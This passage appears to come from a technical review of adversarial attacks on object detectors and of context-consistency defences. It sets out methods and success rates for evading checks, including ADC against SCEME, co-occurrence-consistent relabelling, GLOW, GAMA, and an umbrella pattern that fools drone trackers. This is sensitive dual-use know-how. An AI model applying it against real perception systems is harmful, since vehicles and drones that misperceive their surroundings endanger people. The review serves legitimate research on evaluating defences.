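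PGD cannot solve this directly, for two reasons. The predicted class determines which auto-encoder applies, so the second term can jump when a label changes. SCEME's auto-encoders are also separate from the detector, so the attacker can't backpropagate from the reconstruction error to the pixels. This separation only hides the gradient, as a rounding filter does.

ADC gets around both obstacles by splitting the problem into three stages:

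1. Perturb the image with an iterative sign attack, much like PGD, until the detector gives the victim object its false label. The other regions keep their true labels as targets.
2. Extract the profiles from the perturbed image and adjust the profiles themselves, leaving the pixels alone, so that the auto-encoders rebuild them more accurately.
3. Perturb the image again so that the detector produces both the desired labels and the adjusted profiles, keeping the total change within the budget.

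After the first stage, the attacker knows which auto-encoder applies to each region. The attacker then needs gradients only through the auto-encoders in the second stage and only through the detector in the third. Yin and colleagues used ten steps for the first stage and one for each of the others, so evading the check took little extra computation.

ADC has no attack plan that assigns false labels to other objects, but the detector sometimes reported supporting objects anyway. In one photograph, the attack made the detector label a car as a TV monitor, and the detector also labelled part of the car park as a table. In another, the detector labelled a car as a bicycle and reported a person on top of it.

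Yin and colleagues used an l∞ budget of 10 and set the alarm threshold so that 10% of clean images failed the check. The ordinary attack in the table is designed only to fool the detector. The joint success rate is the fooling rate multiplied by the bypass rate.

| Dataset and goal | Ordinary attack: fooling | Bypass | Joint | ADC: fooling | Bypass | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, mislabelling | 97.02% | 19.92% | 19.3% | 88.63% | 90.51% | 80.2% |
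| VOC, hiding | 98.57% | 30.14% | 29.7% | 98.57% | 87.20% | 86.0% |
| VOC, appearing | 90.51% | 43.62% | 39.5% | 68.20% | 96.39% | 65.7% |
| COCO, mislabelling | 93.07% | 11.89% | 11.1% | 86.90% | 83.67% | 72.7% |
| COCO, hiding | 97.27% | 11.19% | 10.9% | 90.82% | 75.52% | 68.6% |
| COCO, appearing | 78.13% | 19.35% | 15.1% | 66.36% | 86.08% | 57.1% |

The check stops most ordinary attacks. ADC fools the detector slightly less often than they do, but it passes the check far more often. For mislabelling on PASCAL VOC, the share of attempts that both fool the detector and pass the check rises from about 19% with ordinary attacks to about 80% with ADC.

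The bypass rates are even worse for the defender than they look, because only 90% of clean images pass the check. On PASCAL VOC, 90.5% of successful mislabelling attacks pass, so at this threshold the check flags them no more often than it flags clean images. It flags appearing attacks less often than it flags clean images. The check is still somewhat useful on MS-COCO, where it flags 16% of the successful mislabelling attacks and 24% of the hiding attacks. A threshold with fewer false alarms would be more practical, but it would let more attacks through.

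### When the attacker has to guess the check

In the grey-box test, the attacker knew the design of the detector and the check, but not their parameters or training data. Yin and colleagues trained a surrogate system on different photographs from the same source, computed the perturbations on it, and applied them to the system under attack.

| Dataset and goal | Fooling | Bypass | Joint | Joint, white-box |
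|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, mislabelling | 88.05% | 92.34% | 81.3% | 80.2% |
| VOC, hiding | 85.33% | 86.57% | 73.9% | 86.0% |
| VOC, appearing | 68.09% | 96.38% | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| COCO, mislabelling | 76.25% | 83.86% | 63.9% | 72.7% |
| COCO, hiding | 90.82% | 75.89% | 68.9% | 68.6% |
| COCO, appearing | 60.51% | 85.98% | 52.0% | 57.1% |

The bypass rates barely change, which suggests that two auto-encoder banks trained on similar photographs learn nearly the same normal profile. Keeping the check's parameters secret therefore gives little protection. However, the surrogate had the same design and classes as the victim, so the test doesn't show how well ADC would transfer to a different detector or a different kind of check.

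### The cost that remains

The check still makes the attack harder, but its use of context explains only part of the drop in success. On PASCAL VOC, an ordinary mislabelling attack succeeds 97.0% of the time with no check, while ADC succeeds 80.2% of the time against SCEME. A filter that rejected 10% of images at random would reduce the 97.0% to 87.3%, so the use of context accounts for only about 7 of the 17 points. On MS-COCO, the random filter would reduce success from 93.1% to 83.8%, and ADC succeeds 72.7% of the time, so context accounts for about 11 points.

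ADC does worse when it can perturb only the target object. Joint success on PASCAL VOC falls from 80.2% to 59.2% for mislabelling and from 65.7% to 32.9% for appearing attacks. On MS-COCO, it falls from 72.7% to 59.2% for mislabelling and from 57.1% to 38.6% for appearing attacks. Nearly all of the decline comes from the fooling rate, while the bypass rate stays near or above 90%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's inability to adjust the surroundings to fit the false label. A simpler explanation is that the perturbation covers fewer pixels. They didn't run an ordinary attack with the same restriction to separate the two explanations.

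Hiding is less affected because a missing object rarely makes a scene implausible. On MS-COCO, the restricted hiding attack had a higher joint success rate than the unrestricted one (73.5% compared with 68.6%).

ADC's joint success also tended to be lower on images with more objects. Yin and colleagues suspect that extra objects make it harder to alter the target while keeping every other object consistent with it. This fits the lower success rates on MS-COCO, whose photographs contain over three times as many objects as those in PASCAL VOC. SCEME also generally detects ordinary attacks better in crowded scenes.

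A more robust detector might make the attack even harder. ADC's third stage has to control the labels and a long list of internal features within one budget, which should be more difficult if adversarial training has made those features stable. Yin and colleagues did not test that combination. SCENE-BERT receives only labels and positions, so it needs a different attack, but the attacker doesn't need its gradients either. Choosing labels that fit together can be enough, as in the zero-query attack by Cai and colleagues on the co-occurrence check.

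### Checks on movement and physical properties

Later checks, many of them for vehicles, add evidence not found in a single photograph. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which predicts an object's class from how its bounding box moves and changes size over time, and raises an alarm if this class differs from the detector's label. In real-world tests with displayed and projected patches, it detected 96% of attacks on average.

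PercepGuard has little to detect when an attack does not change an object's label. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts an object's boxes slightly so that a self-driving car predicts the wrong path for it. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes.

*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates each object's three-dimensional size, surface texture, behaviour and interactions with other road users, then chooses the set of labels that best fits all of this evidence. Interactions help because other road users react to what an object really is. If the detector labels a car as a pedestrian, the driver behind will still follow it as they would any car.

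PhySense detected more than 99% of mislabelled objects on three driving datasets and restored the correct label for more than 98%, with false-positive rates of up to about 5%. It relied more on each object's physical size than on interactions between objects. Removing size lowered the share of correct labels from 98.3% to 70.2%, while removing interactions lowered it to 88.6%.

Yu and colleagues also ran PercepGuard and DiffPure on the same task. PercepGuard detected 95.9% of attacks but had a false-positive rate of 23.3%. DiffPure restored the correct label for only about a quarter of the objects, partly because its diffusion model was trained on smaller images than the detector used. They also tested PhySense against attackers who knew about the defence, and conclude that it makes attacks significantly harder but is "not bulletproof".

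*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks whether an object's parts match its label. The paper reports that an adaptive attack needs perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking. This is a serious obstacle to attacks that use faint noise, but less of one to an attacker who can carry a large, visible pattern.

*FlyTrap* (2025) uses such a pattern, printed on an umbrella, against drones that follow a person. The pattern shrinks the drone's tracking box, so the drone flies closer to keep the person at the same apparent size. An adaptive version also keeps the tracking results consistent over space and time. The table shows how often VOGUES raised an alarm, averaged over four tracking models.

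| What the person carries | Alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7% |
| Ordinary umbrella | 66.3% |
| FlyTrap umbrella | 88.8% |
| Adaptive FlyTrap umbrella | 52.4% |

The adaptive umbrella sets off fewer alarms than an ordinary one. A defender who raised the threshold enough to tolerate ordinary umbrellas would therefore probably miss most of these attacks. The added constraint lowered the attack's average success in tracking tests only slightly, from about 54% to 48%. FlyTrap also evaded VisionGuard, a third check, at every threshold tested, though this was in a simulation with a single attack sequence.

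### Comparing the image with something outside it

Another approach compares a model's output with evidence from outside that output. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) does this for vision-language models, which describe pictures in words. A text-to-image model draws a new picture from the description, and an image encoder measures how similar the new picture is to the original. If an attack makes the model describe a street as a kitchen, the new picture will show a kitchen. A false but perfectly coherent description should therefore fail this check, whereas SCENE-BERT would pass it.

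To resist adaptive attackers, MirrorCheck picks the generator and the encoder at random and adds a fresh perturbation to the encoder's output for each use. Fares and colleagues report that it remains effective under strong adaptive attacks. Earlier randomised defences were also reported to be effective until attackers defeated them by averaging gradients over the random choices, so independent tests would be valuable. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also relies on vision-language models for its check.

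*AD²* (2026) compares overlapping views from three cameras on a self-driving car, both with each other and across successive moments. This may reveal a perturbation that affects the cameras differently. However, the check is a supervised classifier, so it may do worse on attacks unlike those in its training data.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) proposes a defence for robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions. The defence compares the image with readings from the robot's own body sensors, and assumes the attacker can't alter those readings. One of the paper's test attacks adds a natural-looking second robot arm to the image. Checks for strange visual patterns have difficulty detecting the false arm, but it can conflict with the sensor readings. An attacker would have to make the image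 match the robot's real position, which is harder than making the image internally consistent. However, the sensors only measure the robot's own body, so they can't confirm whether the object in front of it is a cup or a knife.

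## Attacks that relabel a whole scene consistently

A co-occurrence check uses only the detector's list of labels, so an attacker can try to pass it by choosing a believable list, without the gradient computation that ADC needed against SCEME. Researchers developed this idea in three attacks between 2021 and 2024, all of which spread ordinary l∞ noise over the whole picture. The 2021 attack targeted detectors with no consistency check, so its results show whether false labels that fit together also help fool the detector itself.

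### Helper objects with no check to pass

In the 2021 attack by Cai and colleagues, the helper objects are there to support the false label through the detector's own use of context. The attack adds them one at a time:

1. Plan a false label for the victim object only.
2. Compute a perturbation for this plan on two surrogates, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, by lowering a weighted sum of their losses.
3. Send the image to the victim detector and read the labels and boxes it returns.
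4. Stop if the false label appears in the right place. Otherwise add one helper object to the plan and go back to step 2, with at most six queries in all.

The attacker draws each helper's label at random, using the co-occurrence probabilities for the target label. Each draw ignores the other helpers, because estimating how often larger groups of objects appear together would take far more data. The attack first uses objects already in the scene as helpers and, if there are too few, adds phantom objects, placed and sized using the average distance and size for that pair of classes. In one photograph, the attack made a detector report a cow as a sofa by also relabelling a person and another cow as chairs.

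The test used 500 photographs from PASCAL VOC and 500 from MS-COCO, each with two to six objects. The target labels were absent from the original scene. The table gives the average fooling rate on six detectors, including two detection transformers, that the attacker had not used as surrogates.

| Dataset and budget | Victim object only | With randomly labelled helpers | With helpers chosen from context |
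|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 10 | 17.6% | 26.7% | 29.2% |
| VOC, 20 | 28.9% | 40.3% | 45.7% |
| VOC, 30 | 34.5% | 45.8% | 51.0% |
| COCO, 10 | 10.5% | 13.9% | 17.6% |
| COCO, 20 | 18.6% | 27.9% | 30.4% |
| COCO, 30 | 21.8% | 31.4% | 34.9% |

The attack's success rates differ a lot between detectors. At a budget of 30 on VOC, the full attack fooled FreeAnchor on 63.6% of images and the transformer DETR on 40.2%.

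Using helper objects chosen from context raised the average fooling rate by 7 to 17 percentage points over attacking the victim object alone. But helper objects with random labels and positions account for about 70% of that gain, and choosing them from context added between 2.5 and 5.4 points.

Random helpers may work partly because they give the attacker more attempts. The attack on the victim object alone uses one plan, while both kinds of helper attack try a new plan after each failure. If each attempt had an independent 17.6% chance of success, at least one of six attempts would succeed 69% of the time. Attempts on the same image are far from independent, but even a weak effect of this kind could explain much of the gain. Changing the other objects' labels may also help by removing context that supported the victim's true label.

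Cai and colleagues found that the fooling rate rises quickly with the first few helpers and levels off at four or five. Since the attack stops at its first success, allowing more helpers can't lower the rate. These results therefore can't show whether a plan with five helpers works better than a plan with one. The five-helper plan might work worse, because all the objects share one perturbation budget.

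### One attempt against a detector with a check

In their zero-query attack of 2022, Cai and colleagues removed the queries and added a co-occurrence check to the victim. Their opening example is a street scene with a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign. An attacker who turns only the crosswalk into a boat leaves the list person, boat and stop sign. The check flags it because boats and stop signs never appear together in the training data. If the attacker also turns the stop sign into water, the list becomes person, boat and water, which passes. (The example is only an illustration, since neither test dataset has a class for crosswalks or water.)

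Usually many lists would pass the check, and the noise can produce some of them more easily than others. The attacker therefore prepares a matrix of perturbation success probabilities. The entry M(i, j) estimates how often an attack with a given budget can turn an object of class i into class j on the surrogate. The attacker measures these rates in advance on training images, then plans each attack as follows:

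1. List the labels that appear together with the target label more than η times.
2. For every other object in the scene, pick the label from this list with the highest entry in that object's row of the matrix.
3. Run PGD once with the complete plan as its target, and send the result.

Suppose that only three labels ever appear with "boat", and that the relevant part of the matrix looks like this (the values are invented):

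| Original object | To "person" | To "water" | To "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Stop sign | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The person keeps the label "person", and the stop sign's label changes to "water". If the two outcomes are independent, the probability that both succeed is 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. Choosing among the three labels at random would give an average probability of 19%.

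The matrix takes a lot of work to prepare because it depends on the surrogate, the budget and the attack method. The 20 classes of VOC allow 380 changes of label, and the 80 classes of COCO allow 6,320. The published procedure compares each helper's label with the target label but not with the labels of the other helpers. If "boat" and "traffic light" have each appeared with "person" but never with each other, a plan with "person" as the target could include both, and the defender's check would flag it.

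Cai and colleagues tested the attack on 500 VOC images with two to six objects. Faster R-CNN was the surrogate, and RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox were the unseen detectors. The table gives joint success rates, which the paper calls fooling rates.

| Plan | Budget 10, white-box | Budget 10, unseen detectors | Budget 30, white-box | Budget 30, unseen detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 30.4% | 13.8–17.8% | 35.4% | 27.4–31.2% |
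| Victim object only | 48.2% | 14.0–20.2% | 66.2% | 34.2–37.8% |
| Consistent labels, picked at random | 65.2% | 21.0–24.2% | 91.6% | 46.0–57.0% |
| Consistent labels, picked with the matrix | 70.6% | 23.2–28.2% | 93.0% | 49.2–57.2% |

Most of the benefit comes from choosing consistent labels. On the unseen detectors, the matrix adds an average of 1.7 points at a budget of 30 and 3.3 points at a budget of 10, where the choice of an easy label matters more.

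Attacking only the victim object is a fairer baseline than random labels, because an attacker who ignores context has little reason to relabel the other objects. In this test, objects that heavily overlap the victim also get its false label. The full method gains 15 to 22 points over this baseline on the unseen detectors at a budget of 30, and 8 to 13 points at a budget of 10.

The rates also depend on the surrogate. With Libra R-CNN as the surrogate, the full method's joint success on unseen detectors was 35.2% to 48.8% at a budget of 30 and 14.8% to 25.4% at a budget of 10.

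An attacker who gets feedback from the detector eventually does better than one limited to a single attempt. At a budget of 30, the single attempt roughly matches the older sequential attack after two queries, but after five queries the sequential attack's success rate reaches 61.2% to 71.0%. A service that shows users what its detector found is therefore easier to attack than one that doesn't.

Joint success also doesn't require the whole plan to work. In one example, a sequential attack tried to turn a dog, a sofa, a cat and a person into boats. The detector reported two boats and missed the cat and the person. The attack counted as a success because the detector labelled the dog a boat, and missed objects can't conflict with other labels. The zero-query attack on the same photograph failed because it made the detector miss the dog. Such misses are more common at low budgets.

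### Copying the layout of a real photograph

A list of compatible labels can still describe an odd picture, such as one with a traffic light lying along the bottom edge. Bao, Liu and colleagues dealt with this in *GLOW* (2024) by taking the false labels from a real photograph with a similar layout. Given a victim object and a target label, the attack makes its plan in four steps:

1. Collect the COCO training photographs that contain the target label.
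2. For each photograph, measure how well a box with that label overlaps the victim object's box. This gives a score s₁ from 0 to 1.
3. Pair the scene's other boxes with boxes in the photograph so that the mismatch in position and size is as small as possible. The average mismatch is s₂.
4. Take the photograph with the highest value of s₁ − 0.5 · s₂ among those that match more than 95% of the objects, and copy its labels.

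For example, a photograph with s₁ = 0.6 and s₂ = 0.2 scores 0.5. One with a better-placed target object (s₁ = 0.7) but a poor match elsewhere (s₂ = 0.8) scores only 0.3. When every object has a match, all the labels come from one photograph, so every pair of labels has appeared together at least once. This closes the gap in the zero-query procedure.

The attack also handles requests that don't name a victim object, such as making the detector report a refrigerator somewhere. It models the usual position and size of each class with a mixture of five Gaussian distributions, then chooses the existing box that best suits the target label.

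Bao and colleagues tested joint success with a co-occurrence check and then added a stricter layout measure. This measure, defined in their supplement, compares the detector's boxes with those in every annotated photograph in a reference set. A box counts as matched if it has an overlap above 0.5 with a box of the same label in the photograph. The scene passes if its match rate with at least one photograph is above one half.

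The table gives zero-query results at a budget of 30 for attacks that must make the detector mislabel a given object. The attacked detector was DETR for 3,792 COCO images and RetinaNet for 500 Pascal images. The lower figure in each range is for target labels far in meaning from the objects in the scene, and the higher figure is for labels close in meaning.

| Plan | COCO, co-occurrence check | COCO, with layout measure | Pascal, co-occurrence check | Pascal, with layout measure |
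|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim object only | 8–23% | 1–3% | 13–27% | 4–13% |
| Random labels | 12–27% | 1–4% | 10–26% | 2–6% |
| Same false label for every object | 21–38% | 1–3% | 10–31% | 4–11% |
| Cai and colleagues, 2021 | 18–34% | 1–2% | 8–30% | 3–11% |
| GLOW | 21–35% | 2–4% | 11–33% | 5–18% |

GLOW has the highest or joint highest success rate in both layout columns, but those rates are only 2% to 4% on COCO and 5% to 18% on Pascal. Bao and colleagues report an average relative improvement of about 30% over earlier methods. A rise from 3% to 4% would be a relative improvement of 33%, but would add only one success per hundred attempts.

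With a budget of 10 on COCO, GLOW's zero-query success was 7% to 17% under the co-occurrence check and at most 1% with the layout measure. Loosening the attacker's goal didn't help much. When the target label could appear anywhere in a plausible layout, GLOW succeeded on 3% to 5% of COCO images and 10% to 19% of Pascal images at a budget of 30. When the detector had to report exactly two objects with that label, success was 1% on COCO and 2% to 3% on Pascal.

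These figures don't establish that the layout measure is a strong defence, because neither the paper nor its supplement gives the share of untouched photographs that pass it. A crowded street may have no close match in the reference set, and a check that rejects most genuine scenes would be useless in practice. GLOW's white-box results also suggest that the measure is hard to satisfy. On COCO, 85% to 89% of attacks succeeded under the co-occurrence check, but only 20% to 22% did when the layout also had to pass. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector should be able to carry out most of the plan, so part of the drop probably comes from scenes where even the best-matching photograph doesn't line up closely.

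This comparison favours GLOW, because GLOW builds its plans by searching for a similar annotated photograph and the layout measure does nearly the same. Bao and colleagues therefore also asked three people which of two attacked results looked more realistic. In one set of comparisons, the judges preferred GLOW to the 2021 plan in 57% of pairs on Pascal and 63% on COCO. They saw only the labelled boxes, next to the closest real layout from COCO. This setup could also have favoured an attack that copies real layouts.

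### Why random labels do so badly

In the zero-query test on VOC, the success rate was 35.4% with random labels and 93.0% with the full method. This large apparent benefit from context could arise because the check rejects random lists, or because consistent labels fool the detector more easily. Most of the evidence supports the first explanation, but it is indirect, because Cai and colleagues report only how often an attack both fools the detector and passes the check.

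Raising the noise budget from 20 to 50 leaves the white-box success rate for random labels between 34.0% and 36.8%. More noise makes almost any label easier to reach, but it can't make clashing labels fit together. If about two thirds of random lists failed the check, the success rate would level off near 35%. For example, if 70% of all label pairs have appeared together and the pairs are independent, a list with two different labels passes 70% of the time, a list with three passes 34% of the time, and a list with four passes 12% of the time.

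The 2021 attack was tested on detectors without a check, so its results can be compared with the zero-query test, where the victim system runs one. At a budget of 30 on VOC, helper objects with random labels raised the 2021 attack's average fooling rate on unseen detectors by 11 points over attacking the victim object alone. In the zero-query test, random labels did 7 points worse than attacking the victim object alone. Choosing labels from context instead of at random added about 5 points without the check and 23 points with it. These results suggest that the detector's own use of context explains perhaps a fifth of the 23-point gap, although the designs aren't identical, since the older attack had several attempts and two surrogates.

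If the check lowers the success of random labels, a more lenient check should raise it. The check should be more lenient on COCO, which has many more training photographs than VOC and so should have fewer pairs of labels that never appear together. In the zero-query test on COCO, random labels reached 55.4% white-box joint success at a budget of 30, compared with 82.8% for the full method. On the three unseen detectors, random labels scored 21.6% to 31.8% and the full method 29.8% to 46.0%. The gap on those detectors averaged 11 points, less than half of the 25 points on VOC.

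GLOW's tests on Pascal fit the same explanation. Its reference data come from COCO. Bao and colleagues report that random labels achieved 71% to 76% white-box success on Faster R-CNN in one test. That is about twice the ceiling in the zero-query study, which used images from the same collection. GLOW also makes the attack easier by choosing the largest confidently detected object as its victim, but that wouldn't help if the check rejected the list of labels.

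### When attacker and defender share a table

The zero-query attacker chooses labels using the same co-occurrence table as the victim's check. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely realistic, because the attacker and victim may have different training data and label sets that only partly overlap. They leave tests with different tables or different kinds of context to later research.

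A mismatch could matter a great deal. If a camera watches one road junction, its owner can build the table from that camera's own images. The list person, boat and water would pass a check against a table built from general photographs but fail against the junction's table, which contains no boats. A higher threshold η would have a similar effect but would cause more false alarms.

Cai and colleagues give some evidence that an attacker can approximate another party's table. They compared the co-occurrence probabilities of VOC and COCO for the 20 classes the datasets share, and found an average correlation of 0.90 between matching rows. This probably overstates the similarity that matters to a check. "Person" has a high probability in nearly every row of both tables, and one large shared entry can produce a high correlation even if the small entries differ. The check depends on which entries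 are exactly zero, but whether a rare pair appeared once or never barely changes the correlation.

An attacker can pass a co-occurrence check without any table by giving every object the same false label. If the detector returns five boats and nothing else, the check has no pair of different labels to reject. In GLOW's zero-query test on COCO, this plan succeeded 21% to 38% of the time, at least as often as every other plan under the co-occurrence check. Even the junction's private table wouldn't catch it, because the check tests only whether labels fit each other, not whether a boat fits the place. The zero-query study didn't include this baseline, so an attacker who knows nothing about context may be able to get part of the benefit that the study attributes to careful planning.

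The same-label plan has to change every object, which can be a disadvantage. In GLOW's white-box test on Pascal with two surrogates, it succeeded 52% to 75% of the time, while attacking the victim object alone succeeded 67% to 82%. If the check is lenient, most single changes pass, so noise added to the other objects is partly wasted. The plan also fails if one object keeps a true label that clashes with the false one. The poor results under the layout measure suggest that a defender could catch many of these attacks by also checking positions, backgrounds or unusual numbers of identical objects.

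### Defences absent from the tests

None of the three studies attacked a detector that was adversarially trained or protected by a learned purifier. The 2021 study and GLOW used no context-agnostic defence. The zero-query study tried one, JPEG compression at a quality setting of 95, which is very mild.

Cai and colleagues describe their attack as resilient to this compression, mainly because it still compared well with the sequential attack when both were compressed. Comparing each attack with and without JPEG makes theirs look less resilient at small budgets. The table shows average joint success on the three unseen detectors for VOC.

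| Plan | Budget 10 | Budget 10, with JPEG | Budget 30 | Budget 30, with JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 15.7% | 11.7% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| Victim object only | 16.3% | 12.7% | 35.7% | 30.8% |
| Full method | 26.3% | 17.4% | 53.5% | 49.2% |

At a budget of 10, JPEG compression removed a third of the full method's successes and almost halved the method's lead over random labels. At a budget of 30, it removed only 8%. The attackers did not adapt to the compression, so these figures may overstate how well it works against an attacker who expects it.

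A filter and a consistency check could reinforce each other. If an attack must relabel three objects, and each change has an independent 90% chance of success, all three work 73% of the time. If a filter lowers each chance to 60%, all three work only 22% of the time, and any object that recovers its true label may help the check detect the false labels on the others. The success rate of an attack that changes one label would fall only from 90% to 60%. The JPEG results fit this reasoning at a budget of 10, where the full method lost 34% of its successes and the attack on the victim object alone lost 22%. They don't fit it at a budget of 30, where the losses were 8% and 14%. Objects that vanish instead of recovering their labels would weaken the effect, since the check can't flag them.

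In the 2021 and 2022 studies, the "unseen" victim detectors came from the same software collection as the surrogates and had learned from the same COCO training images. A company's private detector, trained on its own data, could be harder to attack. None of the tested detectors is newer than 2021. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, improved transfer by combining several surrogates. They found that normalising the weight of each surrogate's loss was critical, and that adjusting the weights to suit the victim helped further. Their method can produce a single perturbation that fools several detectors and segmentation models, which label every pixel. Better transfer could also make a consistent plan more likely to succeed.

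Zlotnikov and colleagues showed in 2026 that newer detectors still depend on context, so helper objects may still influence them. The same study found that changing the context of objects in the training images helped detectors separate objects from their surroundings and improved their performance. Such training might reduce the few points that context added in the 2021 attack. It would not help a co-occurrence check, which passes any consistent list however the detector produced it.

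## Blurring, purification and adversarial training against an attack trained on scenes

Of the attacks that use scenes, GAMA has been tested most directly against context-agnostic defences. Aich and colleagues ran it against a median filter, the NRP purifier and an adversarially trained network, all with a perturbation budget of 10. The attacker sends one altered image to an unknown model and succeeds if the model's answer is wrong in any way.

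### How the generator learns

During training, a surrogate classifier converts the clean photograph and the generator's altered copy, whose changes are clipped to the allowed budget, into two lists of 512 features, z and ẑ. CLIP, a model that matches text to images, encodes the clean photograph as a third list, c, and a caption as a fourth, t.

The caption names a plausible pair of classes and is the least fitting of a random sample (16 captions in the published settings). For a picture of a sofa and a bottle, it might name a car and a bicycle. The generator learns to lower the sum of three losses:

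- The surrogate loss falls as ẑ becomes less similar to z.
- The image loss falls as ẑ moves away from c. CLIP learned from about 400 million pictures with text, so Aich and colleagues expect its features to carry over to unknown victims.
- The text loss falls as ẑ moves towards t and away from z.

Only the text loss uses relations between objects:

L_text = (1/512) · ( ‖ẑ − t‖² + max(0, 1 − ‖ẑ − z‖) )

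The training procedure scales every list of features to length 1 before computing the losses. Consider an example with two features instead of 512, where z = (1, 0) and t = (0, 1). With no perturbation, ẑ equals z and this loss is 2 + 1 = 3, ignoring the factor in front. If the noise turns ẑ to (0.6, 0.8), the loss falls to 0.40 + 0.11 = 0.51. The second term is zero once ẑ is at least 1 away from z, which is an angle of at least 60 degrees, and then only the term that compares ẑ with the caption contributes to the loss.

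Training took about an hour on PASCAL VOC and ten hours on MS-COCO, with a single graphics card.

Undefended models do badly against GAMA. This includes detectors, even though GAMA's generator trains only against a classifier. With MS-COCO as the training set and DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, GAMA cut the average mAP of four detectors, two of them detection transformers, from 59.4 to 5.6. Attacks that follow a plan have to force a chosen label on a chosen object, so this result doesn't show that GAMA is stronger than they are.

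### A simple blur beats a learned purifier

For the defence test, Aich and colleagues used the same generator but different victims, the ImageNet classifiers VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. (They name DenseNet-169 as the third victim in the text but list DenseNet-121 in the results.) Aich, Ta and colleagues (2022) repeated the test in *Supplementary material for "GAMA"* with a generator trained on PASCAL VOC. The table gives average accuracy over the three victims, except in the last row, which covers only one.

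| Defence | GAMA trained on | Attack budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | MS-COCO | 10 | 73.9% | 14.2% |
| None | PASCAL VOC | 10 | 73.9% | 28.7% |
| 3 by 3 median blur | MS-COCO | 10 | 70.1% | 35.9% |
| 3 by 3 median blur | PASCAL VOC | 10 | 70.1% | 37.0% |
| NRP | MS-COCO | 10 | 62.4% | 11.4% |
| NRP | PASCAL VOC | 10 | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| PGD-trained ResNet-50 | Either | 10 | About 45% | About 45% |

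The undefended figures come from the main ImageNet experiment, so the comparison assumes that the defence test used the same images. If it did, the median blur raised accuracy against the MS-COCO generator by 22 points and lowered it by 4 points on clean images. The classifiers still lost about half their accuracy under attack. The benefit also varied by classifier, as ResNet-152 with blurring scored 49.7% under attack and VGG-16 only 20.3%.

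The classifiers did slightly worse under attack with NRP than with no defence, and NRP lowered their scores on clean images by more than 11 points. Aich and colleagues compare the attacks with one another and don't comment on this result. It is hard to reconcile with the earlier results of Naseer and colleagues, in which NRP restored most of a detector's score under an attack from a different generator. The two studies may have used different settings for the purifier. But Wang and colleagues also found little protection in their transfer benchmark, where the momentum attack MI-FGSM fooled the NRP-protected model about as often as it fooled an undefended VGG-16.

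### GAMA's lead over other generators

Aich and colleagues also trained four older generators on the same scenes. GAP and CDA learn from the surrogate's final output, while TAP and BIA learn from the features of a middle layer. This table shows the average accuracy of the three ImageNet victim models when attacked by generators trained on MS-COCO.

| Attack | No defence | Median blur | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|
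| GAP | 40.9% | 45.5% | 38.0% |
| CDA | 48.1% | 51.0% | 44.5% |
| TAP | 32.7% | 38.0% | 25.4% |
| BIA | 35.4% | 42.0% | 27.0% |
| GAMA | 14.2% | 35.9% | 11.4% |

(The published average for BIA under NRP is 23.68%, but the three results behind it average 27.0%.)

GAMA leads TAP, its closest rival, by 18.5 points without a defence, but by only 2.1 points when the images are blurred. With the VOC generators, blurring shrinks the lead from 10.6 points to 1.5, and on ResNet-152 with blurring, both TAP and BIA do more damage than GAMA. Leads this small could be due to chance. When Aich and colleagues trained GAMA five times with different random seeds, accuracy on one undefended classifier ranged from 45.5% to 50.9%. Much of GAMA's advantage over its rivals seems to lie in fine detail that a very small filter removes.

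The defence test used only DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, which also favours GAMA. In the undefended test, across all six ImageNet victims, the MS-COCO generator led the best rival by 17.5 points with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, but by only 1.3 points with ResNet-152. With VGG-19, GAMA trailed TAP by 2.7 points.

None of the generators was trained with the defence in place, but adapting them would be simple. An attacker who expects a median filter or NRP could place it between the generator and the surrogate during training, and the generator would learn perturbations that survive it. Gradients can pass through both defences. A median filter always outputs one of the nine values in its window, so the gradient passes to that pixel, and NRP is a differentiable network.

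Results for CDA hint at what that might achieve. *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks* (Aich, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that CDA smooths its perturbations with a Gaussian filter. The median blur added only 3 points of accuracy against the CDA generator trained on MS-COCO, and it lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 47.5% against the one trained on VOC. If these runs used the smoothing, a generator could probably remain mostly effective against a blur. The 22 points of accuracy that the blur added against GAMA therefore measure protection from an attacker who didn't expect it.

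### The adversarially trained network

Aich and colleagues describe the PGD-trained ResNet-50 as "difficult to break", with GAMA only slightly ahead of the other attacks. Their chart, whose scale runs from 44.8% to 45.6%, shows the network's accuracy on clean images and under each of the five attacks. No attack appears to have lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point.

The network's training budget is unclear. The chart in the main paper is labelled ε = 4, while the matching chart in the supplement is labelled ε = 8. All the attacks used a budget of 10, so the labels presumably refer to training. Accuracy is about 45% in both charts, which suggests that they show the same network and one label is wrong. The robust ImageNet models from 2019 in Bunzel's comparison, which are meant for a budget of 4, were far more accurate on clean images, so an accuracy of 45% fits a training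 budget of 8 better. The attack budget was larger in either case, at 1.25 times a training budget of 8 or 2.5 times a training budget of 4.

This ResNet-50 resisted an attack beyond its training budget, but that is limited evidence of robustness because the attack was probably weak. The surrogate was an ordinary DenseNet-169, and Awad and colleagues found that perturbations from ordinary networks transfer poorly to robust ones. A generator trained against a robust surrogate might do far more damage, but Aich and colleagues did not train one.

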